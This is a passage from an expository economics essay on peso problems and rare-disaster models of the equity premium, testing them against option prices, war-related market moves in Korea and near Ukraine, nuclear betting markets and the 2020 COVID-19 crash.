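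When prices are calm and no crisis follows, that is equally weak evidence that investors were right. Suppose they had ignored the 5 per cent risk and demanded no extra interest. The exchange rate would still have held in six decades out of ten, and the researcher would have found their forecasts perfect. If they had priced the risk correctly, she would have concluded from the same exchange-rate record that they were irrational.

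Krugman thinks something similar happened in banking before 2008. He argues that financial companies borrowed cheaply by issuing assets that buyers wrongly thought were safe, then bought assets that only appeared to yield more. Their profits looked real for years because the rare event that would expose the mistake had not happened. Mexican lenders had a similarly good record before 1976, but their returns compensated them for a risk they knew about. To tell the two cases apart, we need evidence about the risk itself, such as the history of earlier devaluations or the state of the government's finances.

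### How this differs from survivorship bias

A peso problem and survivorship bias can both make past returns look too high. A peso problem arises when a disaster does not happen in the period studied, or happens less often than investors had reason to expect. Survivorship bias arises when the places a disaster struck are missing from the data, as Russia and China are from many long-run averages.

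If twenty countries each face the 5 per cent risk for ten years, on average twelve will have no devaluation. A researcher who studies only one of those twelve has a peso problem, even if her data are complete. If she sets out to study all twenty, but the eight that devalued have closed their markets and left no prices, she has survivorship bias. She can correct survivorship bias by finding the missing records, but for the peso problem she needs more years, more countries or option prices.

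Adding countries to the sample helps only if their disasters are largely independent. Data from twenty countries that would all suffer in the same nuclear war provide little more information about its probability than data from one.

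## Rare-disaster models and what options reveal

Lenders to Mexico earned extra interest for more than twenty years because they feared a devaluation. Some economists think American shareholders have likewise earned extra returns because they fear an economic collapse worse than any the country has had. If so, the gap between the returns on shares and safe debt partly reflects how much investors fear a catastrophe.

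### The equity premium puzzle

Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, found that American shares returned 6.98 per cent a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while safe short-term debt returned 0.80 per cent. Standard theory explains only a small part of this gap, which is called the equity premium. In simple models the premium is about γσ², where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion and σ is the standard deviation of annual consumption growth. In the American data σ was only about 3.6 percentage points, so even a coefficient of 10, the highest that Mehra and Prescott would consider, gives a premium of about 1.3 points. A coefficient that high also implies a safe interest rate of about 12 per cent, because people who expect to grow richer would want to borrow so much. When Mehra and Prescott required a safe rate of no more than 4 per cent, the largest premium they could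 get was 0.35 points.

### Rietz's crash

Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, kept the same model but added a very rare crash. Shareholders demand a high return because of what they would lose in it, and they collect that return for as long as no crash happens. Rietz tried crashes of three sizes and looked for combinations that came close to the American figures, such as these:

| What happens in the crash year | Chance per year (per cent) | Coefficient of risk aversion |
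|---|---|---|
| Consumption falls by a quarter | 1.4 | 8.85 |
| Output halves | 0.3 | 5.30 |
| Output falls by about 98 per cent | 0.1 | 1.04 |

The mildest crash is about as bad as the Great Depression but takes one year instead of four, and it explains the equity premium only if people are extremely averse to risk. With the worst crash, a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year is enough to explain the whole premium even if people are only mildly averse to risk.

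In a reply also called *The Equity Risk Premium*, Mehra and Prescott (1988) pointed out that, under the theory, real interest rates should fall when the danger of a crash grows and rise when it recedes, because people who fear a crash want safe debt. Americans were probably afraid of another depression just after the Second World War and less afraid later, but real rates did not rise significantly. If the feared crash was a nuclear war, its probability must have been low before 1945 and higher before the Cuban missile crisis than after it. Interest rates did not follow this pattern either.

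### Barro's sixty disasters

Many economists also thought that Rietz's crashes were too big and too frequent to be realistic. Robert Barro answered them by counting real ones. His *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) found 60 occasions on which output per head fell by at least 15 per cent in one of 35 countries. That is a chance of 1.7 per cent a year for each country. The average fall was 29 per cent, and the largest, in Germany and Greece around the end of the Second World War, was 64 per cent. Wars account for 33 of the 60.

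His formula for the premium is:

premium = γσ² + p(1 − q) × average of [(1 − b)^(−γ) − (1 − b)^(1−γ) − b]

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster, *b* is the fraction of output lost, and *q* is the chance that the government partly defaults on its bills (short-term debt) during the disaster, usually through inflation. Barro assumes that in a default, bills lose as much as shares do.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year of losing half of output, γ is 3, and bills always pay in full. After the disaster, a pound is worth 2³ = 8 times as much as before, so a bill that pays a pound is worth 8 and a share that pays half a pound is worth 4. To compensate, shares must earn 0.01 × (8 − 4), or 4 percentage points, more than bills in every year without a disaster. Disasters cost shareholders an average of half a point a year, which leaves a long-run premium of 3.5 points. Ordinary ups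 and downs add about 0.1. Barro (2005), in *Rare Events and the Equity Premium*, an earlier version of the work, gets 3.4 points for this case with a slightly different calculation.

The half-point is a peso problem. The rest compensates shareholders for risk, and they would still earn it on average over a period with the expected number of disasters.

Using the actual sizes of the 60 disasters, a coefficient of 4 and a 40 per cent chance of default, Barro gets a premium of 3.6 points. Including company debt, which magnifies shareholders' gains and losses, raises the premium to 5.4 points. The premium he measured in seven rich countries was about 7 points. With a coefficient of 3, the model gives only 2.4 points, even with company debt included.

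### How much depends on the Second World War

The largest disasters dominate the result, because the value of an extra pound rises so steeply as people get poorer. With a coefficient of 4, a loss of 64 per cent adds about 44 times as much to the premium as a loss of 29 per cent. A rough calculation from Barro's list shows how much each episode contributes:

| Episode | Number of disasters | Share of the disaster premium (per cent) |
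|---|---|---|
| First World War | 13 | 5 |
| Great Depression | 16 | 5 |
| Spanish Civil War | 2 | 1 |
| Second World War | 18 | 88 |
| Depressions after 1945 | 11 | 2 |

This is awkward for the theory, because government bills did badly in the Second World War. In the five cases for which Barro has data on both, shares lost 13.5 per cent a year after inflation and bills lost 18.0 per cent. In the Great Depression, by contrast, shares lost 15.3 per cent a year while bills gained 7.5 per cent. Fear of a disaster raises the equity premium only if investors expect bills to do better than shares during the disaster.

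Barro judged that 25 of the 60 disasters involved a partial default. These were the wartime cases in countries directly involved in the war. But he applied the same 40 per cent chance of default to all disasters, large and small. If bills had defaulted in exactly those 25 cases, his premium of 3.6 points would, by a rough calculation, shrink to about 0.6.

Barro could reply that American investors trusted their own government's bills more than Germans or Greeks had reason to trust theirs. That is plausible, since the United States has not fought a war on its own territory since the 1860s. But that history would also have given Americans less reason to expect a loss of 64 per cent.

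### Why disaster and extinction move interest rates in opposite directions

Barro's 2005 paper separates disasters that leave property rights intact from the end of the world. In the notation used earlier for the Cold War, where δ is the hazard rate of extinction, his formula for the safe real interest rate is:

r ≈ ρ + γg − ½γ²σ² + δ − p[(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

In the example above, the last term is 0.01 × (8 − 1), or 7 percentage points. A 1 per cent yearly chance of losing half of output therefore lowers the safe rate by 7 points, while a 1 per cent chance of extinction raises it by 1 point. The effects in percentage points are:

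| Danger of 1 per cent a year | Safe interest rate | Expected return on shares | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disaster that halves output | −7 | −3.5 | +3.5 |
| Extinction (returns while the world lasts) | +1 | +1 | 0 |

People save more if they expect a disaster to leave them alive but poor, and less if they expect it to kill them, as with fear of nuclear war. Those who expect to survive also prefer safe bonds to shares, so only a recoverable disaster raises the equity premium. A market wipe-out in which investors lose all their assets affects prices in the same way as extinction.

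Worse disasters make safe bonds more valuable to survivors, but the effect reverses abruptly when nobody survives. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 3, a pound is worth 1,000 times as much to a survivor whose income has fallen by 90 per cent, so even a tiny chance of such a disaster should make safe bonds very expensive. If there are no survivors, the pound is worth nothing. Few people would trust a bond to pay after a 90 per cent collapse, so we shouldn't take the figure of 1,000 literally, but the effect would reverse at extinction whatever the exact figure.

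In Barro's example, the effects of extinction risk and recoverable-disaster risk on the safe rate cancel if extinction is seven times as likely as the recoverable disaster. If savers each year faced a 7 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of losing half their income, the safe rate would be the same as if they faced neither risk.

This is essentially Barro's answer to Mehra and Prescott. A nuclear scare makes a disaster more likely, which lowers the rate on bills, but it also makes default more likely, which raises the rate. He calls the net effect of an event like the Cuban missile crisis "ambiguous". He considered using the Doomsday Clock to measure the danger but decided against it because he thought its editors always treated toughness as dangerous and disarmament as safe. His answer deals with the objection, but it also means that nuclear scares can't confirm the theory,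 since it allows rates to move either way.

Conventional wars provide a clearer test, and Barro thinks they support him. By his estimates, the expected real interest rate in the United States fell from 2.6 per cent in 1914 to −5.7 per cent in 1918, and from 0.6 per cent in 1939 to −6.8 per cent in 1942. This evidence is weaker than it looks because nominal interest rates changed fairly little. Most of the fall in real rates comes from higher expected inflation, which Barro had to estimate from the previous year's price rises. The Federal Reserve also held rates down during the Second World War.

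Inflation-protected bonds, which the United States has issued since 1997, give a real interest rate without an estimate of inflation. Their ten-year yield averaged 3.8 per cent before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 2.2 per cent over the next four years. But it had already fallen to 3.3 per cent in August 2001, and a weak economy could explain some of the later decline.

### Dangers that change over time

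When the chance of disaster is constant, share prices in Barro's model vary far too little. Yearly returns have a standard deviation of about 5 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the seven rich countries he studied. Barro suggested that the chance of disaster changes over time, but in his model a greater danger makes shares more expensive, whereas real investors usually sell shares when a war threatens. If the yearly chance rises permanently from 1.7 to 2.5 per cent, the price goes from 19.6 to 37.0 times earnings, because people save more and put some of their savings into shares.

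Later models avoid this problem. Jessica Wachter's 2013 model lets the probability of disaster rise and fall, and separates people's dislike of risk from their reluctance to shift spending between years. Share prices then fall when the danger grows. Xavier Gabaix's 2012 model, which Finer simplified for his study of the missile crisis, mainly varies how badly shares would do in a disaster, so share prices can swing widely even if the chance of disaster and the safe interest rate stay the same.

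Both models can explain why share prices are so volatile. But nobody can observe the probability or severity of a future disaster directly, and a researcher who infers them from share prices will always find values that fit. Testing the models requires a measure of the danger that doesn't come from share prices.

In a 2011 paper, Henk Berkman, Ben Jacobsen and John Lee built an index from 447 international political crises between 1918 and 2006, and found that changes in it affected both the average return and the volatility of world share prices. Industries more sensitive to crises earned higher returns, as they should if investors demand compensation for this risk. Crises are frequent enough to give such a test some statistical power. *War Discourse and Disaster Premia* reports their count that a country has an international political crisis about once every 15 years but a full-scale war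 only once every 74.

*War Discourse and Disaster Premium* (Hirshleifer, Mai and Pukthuanthong, 2025), the published version of the *New York Times* study, used newspaper coverage instead. An algorithm started from a short list of war-related words, found other words that often appeared with them, and measured how much of each month's news was about war. It used only articles from the previous ten years, so that later events and changes in language could not affect the result. According to the working paper, when war coverage was one standard deviation higher, shares earned an annualised 3.80 percentage points more over the next month. Their average excess return was 6.44 per cent.

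War coverage still explained only 0.39 per cent of the variation in monthly returns. One of the 14 topics could have predicted returns by luck, so the researchers repeated the exercise with words that should have been unrelated to shares. Those words did as well as war in only about 0.5 per cent of trials.

Higher returns after war coverage do not show that investors judged the risk correctly. Hirshleifer and his colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate vivid, unlikely dangers. If investors panic when they read about war, shares become too cheap and later recover, which produces the same pattern as a fair reward for risk.

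### A statistical objection

Christian Julliard and Anisha Ghosh asked in a 2012 paper whether rare events can explain the equity premium puzzle, and answered "probably not". Even when they let investors believe bad years were more likely than the historical record suggests, explaining the premium still required very high risk aversion. They also worked out how likely disasters would have to be to explain the premium with low risk aversion, and simulated histories with those odds. Very few showed a premium as puzzling as the real one, because at those odds a disaster would usually have struck during the period and lowered the average return. The theory also made it harder to explain why some shares earn more than others, since nearly all shares do badly in a disaster.

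Julliard and Ghosh relied mainly on American data, which contain no collapse like those in Germany or Japan. Barro argues that investors also learn from other countries' disasters. But Julliard and Ghosh's objection is hard to answer for anyone who thinks disasters are both large and fairly common, because the United States would then have been unusually lucky to avoid them.

### How a put option prices a crash

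Options can provide more direct evidence because some of them pay only in a crash. Suppose a share index stands at 100. A put option with a strike price of 70 lets its owner sell at 70, so it pays only if the index ends below 70. Traders call this option out of the money because its strike price is below the current index. If investors see a 2 per cent chance of a crash to 50, in which a pound would be worth four times as much to them as usual, the put pays 20 in the crash and costs 0.02 × 4 × 20 = 1.6 today. A put with a strike price of 60 pays 10 and costs 0.8. These figures leave out interest and smaller falls in the index.

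A researcher who sees only these two prices can work out how far the index falls in the crash. If it falls to *x*, the first put pays 70 − *x* and the second pays 60 − *x*. The first costs twice as much, so it must pay twice as much, which means *x* is 50. Dividing the first put's price of 1.6 by its payoff of 20 gives 0.08, which is the chance of the crash multiplied by the extra value of money in it. As with share prices, she cannot separate the chance from the extra value. With puts at many strike prices, she can estimate this product for crashes of different sizes.

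In a 2011 paper, David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin found that options on American shares implied smaller probabilities of extreme outcomes than the international record does. Fear of bad outcomes could still explain the premium, because they could match both the premium and option prices with milder disasters than Barro's.

Ivo Welch used a simpler test in 2016. If the premium is mostly payment for crash risk, investors who buy puts against a crash should have to give up most of it. He found that investors in American shares could have bought this protection and still earned most of the premium. Burnside and colleagues had found that protection took a larger share of carry-trade profits, nearly half.

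Short-term puts protect against a sudden crash but not necessarily against a slow collapse. An investor might buy a one-month put every month with a strike price 15 per cent below the market. If the market then falls by 10 per cent a month for ten months, she loses 65 per cent and none of her puts pays out. Many of Barro's disasters took several years, though prices often fall much faster than output, as they did in 1914 and 1939. A put strategy can therefore look cheap partly because it doesn't cover slow disasters.

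### When the seller cannot pay

The protection a put offers depends on the institutions behind it. On an exchange, a clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and collects deposits from the sellers to cover their losses. This works for crashes the clearing house has planned for, but, as with currency options, it may fail in a war that closes the exchange.

Buyers will pay less for puts if they expect that some crashes will leave them unable to collect. If they think the puts in the example would pay in only one crash out of four, the prices fall from 1.6 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 0.2. The researcher still infers a crash to 50, but estimates it to be only a quarter as likely. Cheap puts are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect a crash like that of 1929, and weaker evidence about a war on American soil. They are no evidence about extinction, because nobody could collect afterward.

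Barro's supporters could argue that options imply smaller disasters than history does because option sellers might be unable to pay in a large one. But a disaster that stops option sellers from paying may also stop the government from honouring its bills, or lead it to pay in money that buys very little. If investors expect that, fear of the disaster no longer explains why shares earn so much more than bills. The argument therefore works only for disasters in which the options clearing house fails to pay but Treasury bills keep most of their real value.

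## Nuclear threats and calm markets since the Cold War

Most nuclear crises since the Cold War have endangered one region more than the rest of the world, which makes investors' fear easier to detect. If investors expect a war in Korea, shares in Seoul should fall further than shares in New York, and options that pay when the Korean won falls should become more expensive.

### South Korean markets and the nuclear tests

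Seoul has over 10 million people and lies close to the North Korean border. In *Are the Markets Afraid of Kim Jong-Il?*, Kim and Roland (2011) measured how South Korea's main share index (the KOSPI), currency and government bond yields moved, compared with foreign markets, in the five days around each of 20 widely reported events between 2000 and 2008. The events they chose included a naval battle in 2002 and North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006.

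Kim and Roland examined 60 possible reactions. Only nine were statistically significant, by a standard so lenient that chance alone would produce at least six. The won lost 1.6 per cent around the nuclear test, its largest reaction to any of the events. They concluded that the North Korean threat was not credible.

This conclusion is too strong, because an event study can't detect a constant danger. A nuclear test shows that a government can build a bomb, but not that it will use one, so investors may have feared war as much before the test as after it. If so, share prices would be permanently lower than in a safer country. South Korean shares have long been cheap by international standards, although a researcher quoted in The Economist in June 2025 (*Investors ignore world-changing events such as war, missile crisis, nuclear meltdown*) blames poor corporate governance.

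Other evidence suggests a small reaction. Asia Business Daily reports that the KOSPI fell on the day of each of North Korea's six nuclear tests. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of six falls would be 1 in 64. Kollias, Papadamou and Psarianos (2014), in *Rogue State Behavior and Markets*, compared nine stock exchanges in the region after the first three tests and found that the second hurt them most. North Korea had announced the first in advance and carried out the third during an existing crisis, so the second was probably the biggest surprise.

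*Does Nuclear Uncertainty Threaten Financial Markets?* (Huh and Pyun, 2018) used Google searches to measure public attention to the tests. Attention to the first test was associated with a lower South Korean share index, but attention to later tests was not. Bank shares did badly throughout. The two studies differ on which test mattered most, perhaps because one measures surprise across nine exchanges and the other attention in one country.

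Jung, Lee and Lee (2021), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Risk on Stock Returns*, built a monthly index of tension from South Korean news reports. Stock returns were lower when tension rose, especially for companies with many fixed assets, such as factories, and for those owned mainly by South Koreans. The paper also cites a study of 13 North Korean military provocations, which found that foreigners bought South Korean shares afterward and did better than local investors. As in Brussels before 1914, people who bought during a scare made money because no great war followed.

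### The argument of August 2017

In August 2017 President Donald Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and North Korea threatened to fire missiles towards the American island of Guam. Jones (2017), in *Nuclear nerves wipe $1 trillion off world stocks*, reported that gold was heading for a weekly gain of about 2 per cent and that the KOSPI had lost 3.2 per cent. Prices recovered within days.

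If a Korean war would halve the value of South Korean shares and investors were indifferent to risk, a fall of 3.2 per cent corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the chance of war. Part of the fall probably had other causes, since share prices worldwide had been very high, but investors did react to the danger.

Options traders had shown some fear earlier. Fortune (2017) reported that options to sell the won had cost more after Trump's election than after North Korea's fifth nuclear test two months before, though traders may also have been worried about his trade policy. By July 2017 the KOSPI had still gained 17.4 per cent for the year.

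The analyst Lars Christensen had claimed that American shares "flatlined" during the Cuban missile crisis. His post *The Cuban missile crisis never happened* (The Market Monetarist, 2014), written about the Russian seizure of Crimea, suggests that investors in 1962 understood that neither side could win a nuclear war and so neither would start one. He was wrong about the prices, and the post also undermines his argument. It argues that central banks can hold up share prices in a crisis by supporting total spending, and that the Federal Reserve did so in late 1962. If so, calm share prices are poor evidence about the risk of war.

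The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017) that a trader can't profit from knowing that nuclear war has become more likely, so she may as well ignore it when she trades. If she expects IBM to cut its dividend, she can sell the shares and buy something else, which lowers the price. But if she expects a nuclear war, she has nothing useful to buy, because bonds and cash may become worthless and nobody may be left to enforce her ownership of land. She could spend everything before the war, but she would get less and less pleasure from each extra pound, and she would be ruined if the war never came.

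Tabarrok compares doing nothing with spending everything, but a small risk justifies only a small response. Suppose a woman who spends £3,000 a month learns of a 5 per cent chance that everyone will die at the end of this month. If an extra pound is worth half as much to her when she spends twice as much, she should spend about £3,160. If she survives, she has only £160 less in savings. If everyone tried to do this, asset prices would in theory fall by about 5 per cent relative to the prices of goods. But few people revise their budgets during a crisis that lasts a week or two, so Tabarrok is probably right that a short extinction scare would barely affect prices. A danger that lasts for decades gives people more time to change how much they save.

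His argument doesn't apply to a war confined to Korea. Foreigners own more than a third of the KOSPI, and they could sell, buy American bonds and expect to live through the war. Investors who bought gold and government bonds that week must have expected someone to honour their claims, and so must those who singled out New York companies to sell in 1962. The Diff's *How Should You Trade a Nuclear War?* makes the related point that a detached investor would sell on news of nuclear danger, but a New Yorker with a missile heading for her city would be more concerned with surviving than with the S&P 500.

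Scott Sumner, another economist, agreed with Tabarrok on Econlib but stressed how small the price change would be. A 0.1 per cent chance of a war that kills 10 million people means 10,000 expected deaths, more than three times the number killed on 11 September 2001. Yet it would probably lower share prices by less than 0.1 per cent, which nobody would notice among ordinary daily movements. Even a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up, as Bunn (2026) stresses in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, and comes to almost 10 per cent over a century.

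Sumner's argument works only for small risks. If investors had decided there was a 20 per cent chance of a war that would halve South Korean share values, the KOSPI should have fallen by about 10 per cent. The actual fall is therefore good evidence that few investors thought war was likely, but they could easily have seen a 1 in 100 chance of it. Sumner also pointed out that investors may have feared something else, such as a lasting break between the United States, Japan and China.

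Saft (2017), in *No one is paid to front run the apocalypse*, blamed much of the calm on fund managers' fear of falling behind the market. That fear may also have limited the fall in prices in 1962. But private investors and hedge funds with more freedom could still profit from a regional war.

### Share prices near Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days later President Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert. In *Markets are in denial about nuclear risk*, published in The Jordan Times, the economist Willem Buiter argued that share and bond prices in Europe, North America and Japan had not fallen meaningfully in response.

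This was wrong for the countries nearest the fighting. Federle, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Proximity to War*, measured share returns in 66 countries from two weeks before the invasion to two weeks after it. Their estimate for a country on Ukraine's border is a loss of 23.1 per cent in logarithmic terms, or about 21 per cent in ordinary ones. Shares did better the further a country or company was from Ukraine:

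| Comparison | Extra return per 1,000 km (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Countries, by distance alone | 2.6 |
| Countries, allowing for trade and EU membership | 1.1 |
| Companies within the same country, near Ukraine | 4.9 |
| Companies within the same country, all of Europe | 4.1 |
| Companies within the same country, whole world | 0.4 (not significant) |

The comparisons within countries are especially useful because they remove the effects of national sanctions and NATO membership. The Polish companies have their headquarters between 35 and 655 km from the Ukrainian border. The estimate of 4.9 points implies a gap of about 3 points between the closest company and the most distant one.

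Defence companies in countries near Ukraine gained about 30 per cent on average, while those elsewhere gained nothing. Options that protect against a sharp fall in the local currency also became relatively more expensive near Ukraine. The same happened in Taiwan, presumably because the invasion made investors take the risk of a Chinese attack more seriously.

The published version, *Proximity to War* (2026), attributes two thirds of the distance effect to trade and the remaining 1.1 points per 1,000 km to the risk that the war would spread. A country bordering Ukraine was about 4,000 km closer than the average country in the sample, so the risk of spread accounts for a difference of 4.4 points between them. If investors were indifferent to risk and expected a war at home to halve share values, they thought such a war about 9 percentage points more likely in the bordering country than in the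 average one. This is probably too high, because refugees and nervous foreign investors could also have lowered share prices near Ukraine. *How do markets respond to war and geopolitics?* (2022), by Chiţu, Eichler and colleagues at the European Central Bank, also uses distance from Kyiv to measure the effect of geopolitical risk on shares.

Comparing countries by distance can't reveal fear of a global nuclear war, because that fear would have lowered share prices in New York as well as Warsaw. Shares in the more distant countries fell by about 6 per cent, but that could be due to higher energy prices. So Buiter may still have been right that investors ignored the worst outcome.

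### Should investors ignore the end of the world?

Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the investment firm BCA Research, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10 per cent, but still advised clients to stay optimistic about shares. He argued that no portfolio would help them after such a war, so they should own assets that would gain value if it did not happen and "largely ignore existential risk".

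Buiter answered in the Daily Maverick that this advice depends on the price. For example, a share might be worth 100 if the danger passes and nothing if civilisation ends. If we ignore interest, a 10 per cent risk makes it worth 90. A surviving investor's gain or loss then depends on whether the price already allows for the danger:

| Price when she buys | Danger passes | Danger stays at 10 per cent and investors price it correctly |
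|---|---|---|
| 90 (danger priced in) | +11 per cent | 0 |
| 100 (danger ignored) | 0 | −10 per cent |

Berezin's advice therefore works well if investors have already priced in the danger, but Buiter thought they had not. He described an "apocalypse-denial bubble" that could burst without a war, earning short sellers a profit. But short sellers would have to guess when other investors would become frightened, and Buiter could say only that denial cannot last for ever.

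To show that shares were overpriced, he also needed evidence that the risk was higher than investors thought. Bunn reports that American agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that Putin would use nuclear weapons if a Ukrainian counter-offensive threatened Crimea. But the first use might have been a single weapon on a battlefield. If there was a 10 per cent chance that a counter-offensive would threaten Crimea, and a 10 per cent chance that one nuclear weapon would lead to global war, the risk of global war by this route was only 0.5 per cent. Investors could have taken the agencies' estimate seriously and still barely changed what they would pay for American shares.

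### Fighting in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 India and Pakistan fought what Bunn calls the first large-scale air battle between nuclear-armed states, and attacked each other with missiles and drones. On 13 June, when Israel attacked Iran, futures on the S&P 500 fell 1.6 per cent. The index soon recovered to around 6,000, close to its record. The Economist reported that "Nothing ever happens" was a popular saying among younger investors, and largely defended them. The United States now exports energy, so a war in the Middle East does less harm to its companies than the oil shock of 1973 did.

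A long run of crises that came to nothing is a good reason to stay calm about the price of oil. It is a poor reason to stay calm about nuclear war because, given the peso problem, it is only weak evidence that there was no risk.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, starting a longer war. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Trump's Denuclearization Talks With Russia and China Rattle Defense Stocks* (2026) put the S&P 500 at 7,767 by mid-October, about 29 per cent above its June 2025 level. Investors who sold after the first attack and stayed out missed a large gain.

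### Betting on a nuclear explosion

Tabarrok thought that a market designed to produce information could still measure the risk of nuclear war. Polymarket, a website for betting on events, came close to offering such a market. Its contracts pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 22 cents suggests a 22 per cent chance. According to Gizmodo's *Polymarket Decides Incentivizing a Nuclear Detonation Might Be a Bad Idea*, Polymarket had allowed bets on a nuclear detonation since at least 2023. CoinDesk's *Polymarket shelves nuclear detonation markets after outcry* reported that over $1.7 million had been traded on the 2025 contract and that the earlier contracts had all ended in "No".

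On 3 March 2026, days after the attack on Iran, Polymarket posted that its traders saw a 22 per cent chance of a nuclear detonation that year. It deleted the post and removed the contract after a public outcry (The Block, *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash*, 2026). Traders had traded at least $650,000 on the question. By comparison, they had bet more than $425 million on geopolitical events in the week to 1 March, according to Fortune (2026).

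The figure of 22 per cent deserves little trust. The contract's title mentioned a detonation, not an attack, so some traders may have been betting on a nuclear test. Anyone who thought the true chance was 2 per cent could also have bet against a detonation for about 78 cents and expected to get back 98 cents on average within ten months. In a large market, traders would have competed for that profit until the price fell.

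Even in a large market, prices would understate the risk of the worst wars, because traders care only about outcomes in which they survive to collect. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a limited nuclear attack and a 10 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone. Traders would ignore the second outcome and price the contract at 0.02/0.90, or about 2.2 cents, although the chance of a detonation is 12 per cent. Tabarrok's suggestion therefore works for limited nuclear wars but not for extinction.

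Critics worried more about who was betting. Several new accounts had made about $1 million in total by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before they happened. *Why did Polymarket trading surge an hour before the Iran war started?* (Overton, 2026) also examined suspicious trades just before the attack. Bets by insiders can make a price more accurate, as they may have done for lithium shares in 1954. But Senator Chris Murphy warned that officials deciding on military action might think about how to profit from it, and said he would introduce a bill to ban bets on war.

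Settling these bets is also difficult. In June 2026 a $345 million contract on peace with Iran was stuck in a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent", according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). Kalshi, a rival regulated in the United States, had offered a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. American rules forbid contracts that let traders profit directly from a death, so when he died, Kalshi paid holders the last price before the news, and traders who had bet that he would lose power did not receive the full dollar.

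## Pandemic risk in prices and the onset of COVID-19

The first reports of COVID-19 were followed by a pandemic, so it is possible to check how well investors judged the risk. The nuclear crises of recent decades do not allow this check, because none led to nuclear war. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, four weeks after the Chinese government locked down Wuhan. They then lost a third of their value in less than five weeks.

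COVID-19 was a recoverable disaster. Stock exchanges stayed open and people who had bet on a crash could collect their winnings, so investors had a strong reason to act on any warning they believed.

### What earlier pandemics did to share prices

The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 40 million people, or 2.1 per cent of the world's population, including about 550,000 Americans, according to *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020). Yet *The Unprecedented Stock Market Reaction to COVID-19* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that journalists did not blame a pandemic for any daily movement of more than 2.5 per cent in American shares between 1900 and late February 2020. The Dow Jones index rose during most of 1918 and 1919. The influenza pandemics of 1957–58 and 1968 each killed at least 100,000 Americans, and journalists linked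 neither to any of the ten large movements in those years.

A count of large daily movements would miss a slow decline. Barro and colleagues compared yearly returns across countries, allowing for deaths in the First World War. At the American influenza death rate of 0.52 per cent, their estimate implies that the pandemic lowered the year's return on shares by about 7 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 16 points to a gain of 2. The estimated loss on government bills, after inflation, was smaller at 3.6 points but much more certain.

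Del Angel, Fohlin and Weidenmier (2021), in *Do Global Pandemics Matter for Stock Prices?*, found a larger role for the disease. They built a weekly index of 149 New York companies from September 1918 to March 1920 and compared it with deaths in 35 cities. The correlation between the index and deaths was −0.73, and deaths accounted for up to 24 per cent of the index's unpredictable movements over 16 weeks.

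Some of this correlation may have nothing to do with influenza. Deaths surged in the autumn of 1918, when the country was still at war, and were mostly much lower during the peacetime boom that followed. Del Angel and colleagues tried to allow for the war by counting newspaper stories about it, but their count does not separate victories from defeats. Some support comes from other countries. In *Death and the stock market*, a study of ten markets, Burdekin (2021) found that European and American shares fell significantly as death rates surged.

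These results are compatible, because shares can lose 7 per cent over several months without falling by 2.5 per cent on any one day. An investor who knew this history in January 2020 would not have expected a pandemic to cut share prices by a third. *What Do Index Options Teach Us About COVID-19?* (Jackwerth, 2020) found that the S&P 500 did not react to more recent outbreaks of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, or to the swine flu of 2009.

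### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

One security did price epidemic risk directly. In June 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds to raise emergency money for poor countries. Buyers received high interest until July 2020, but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. The safer class covered influenza and coronaviruses and paid 6.5 percentage points above a standard bank lending rate. The riskier class covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases, and paid 11.1 points above that rate.

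Investors who were indifferent to risk and expected to lose their whole investment in a payout would have accepted 11.1 points for a yearly risk of about 10 per cent. That 10 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, because investors could also have lost money to an Ebola epidemic in a few African countries, and some of the interest compensated them for holding an unusual bond that was hard to sell.

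For a coronavirus, the conditions for a payout included at least 250 deaths, deaths in more than one country, a growing number of cases and an outbreak that had lasted twelve weeks. Counting from 31 December 2019, when the World Health Organization first received reports of the disease, the twelve weeks ended on 24 March, the day after American shares reached their lowest point. The bonds and some related contracts paid out about $196 million in April. Holders of the riskier class lost everything, and holders of the safer class lost about a sixth of their money.

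### January to July 2020

The main dates come from Jackwerth, from Ramelli and Wagner (2020), in *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, and from Gormsen and Koijen (2020), in *Coronavirus*:

| Date in 2020 | Public news | American shares |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Chinese authorities confirm that the virus spreads between people | Exchange closed for a holiday |
| 23 January | Lockdown of Wuhan | No strong reaction |
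| 19 February | Few known cases in the United States | S&P 500 at a record 3,386 |
| 21–23 February | Outbreaks grow in Italy, Iran and South Korea; Italy locks down almost 50,000 people | Heavy selling from 24 February |
| 11–12 March | World Health Organization declares a pandemic; United States restricts travel from Europe | Fall of 9.5 per cent on 12 March |
| 23 March | Federal Reserve announces support for lending to large companies | 34 per cent below the record |
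| 24 March | Congress close to agreeing a stimulus bill | Rise of almost 10 per cent |
| 20 July | No vaccine yet | S&P 500 at 3,251, 4 per cent below the record |

Baker and colleagues counted 18 movements of more than 2.5 per cent in the 22 trading days from 24 February to 24 March. No other period of that length since 1900 had as many.

### Which companies fell first

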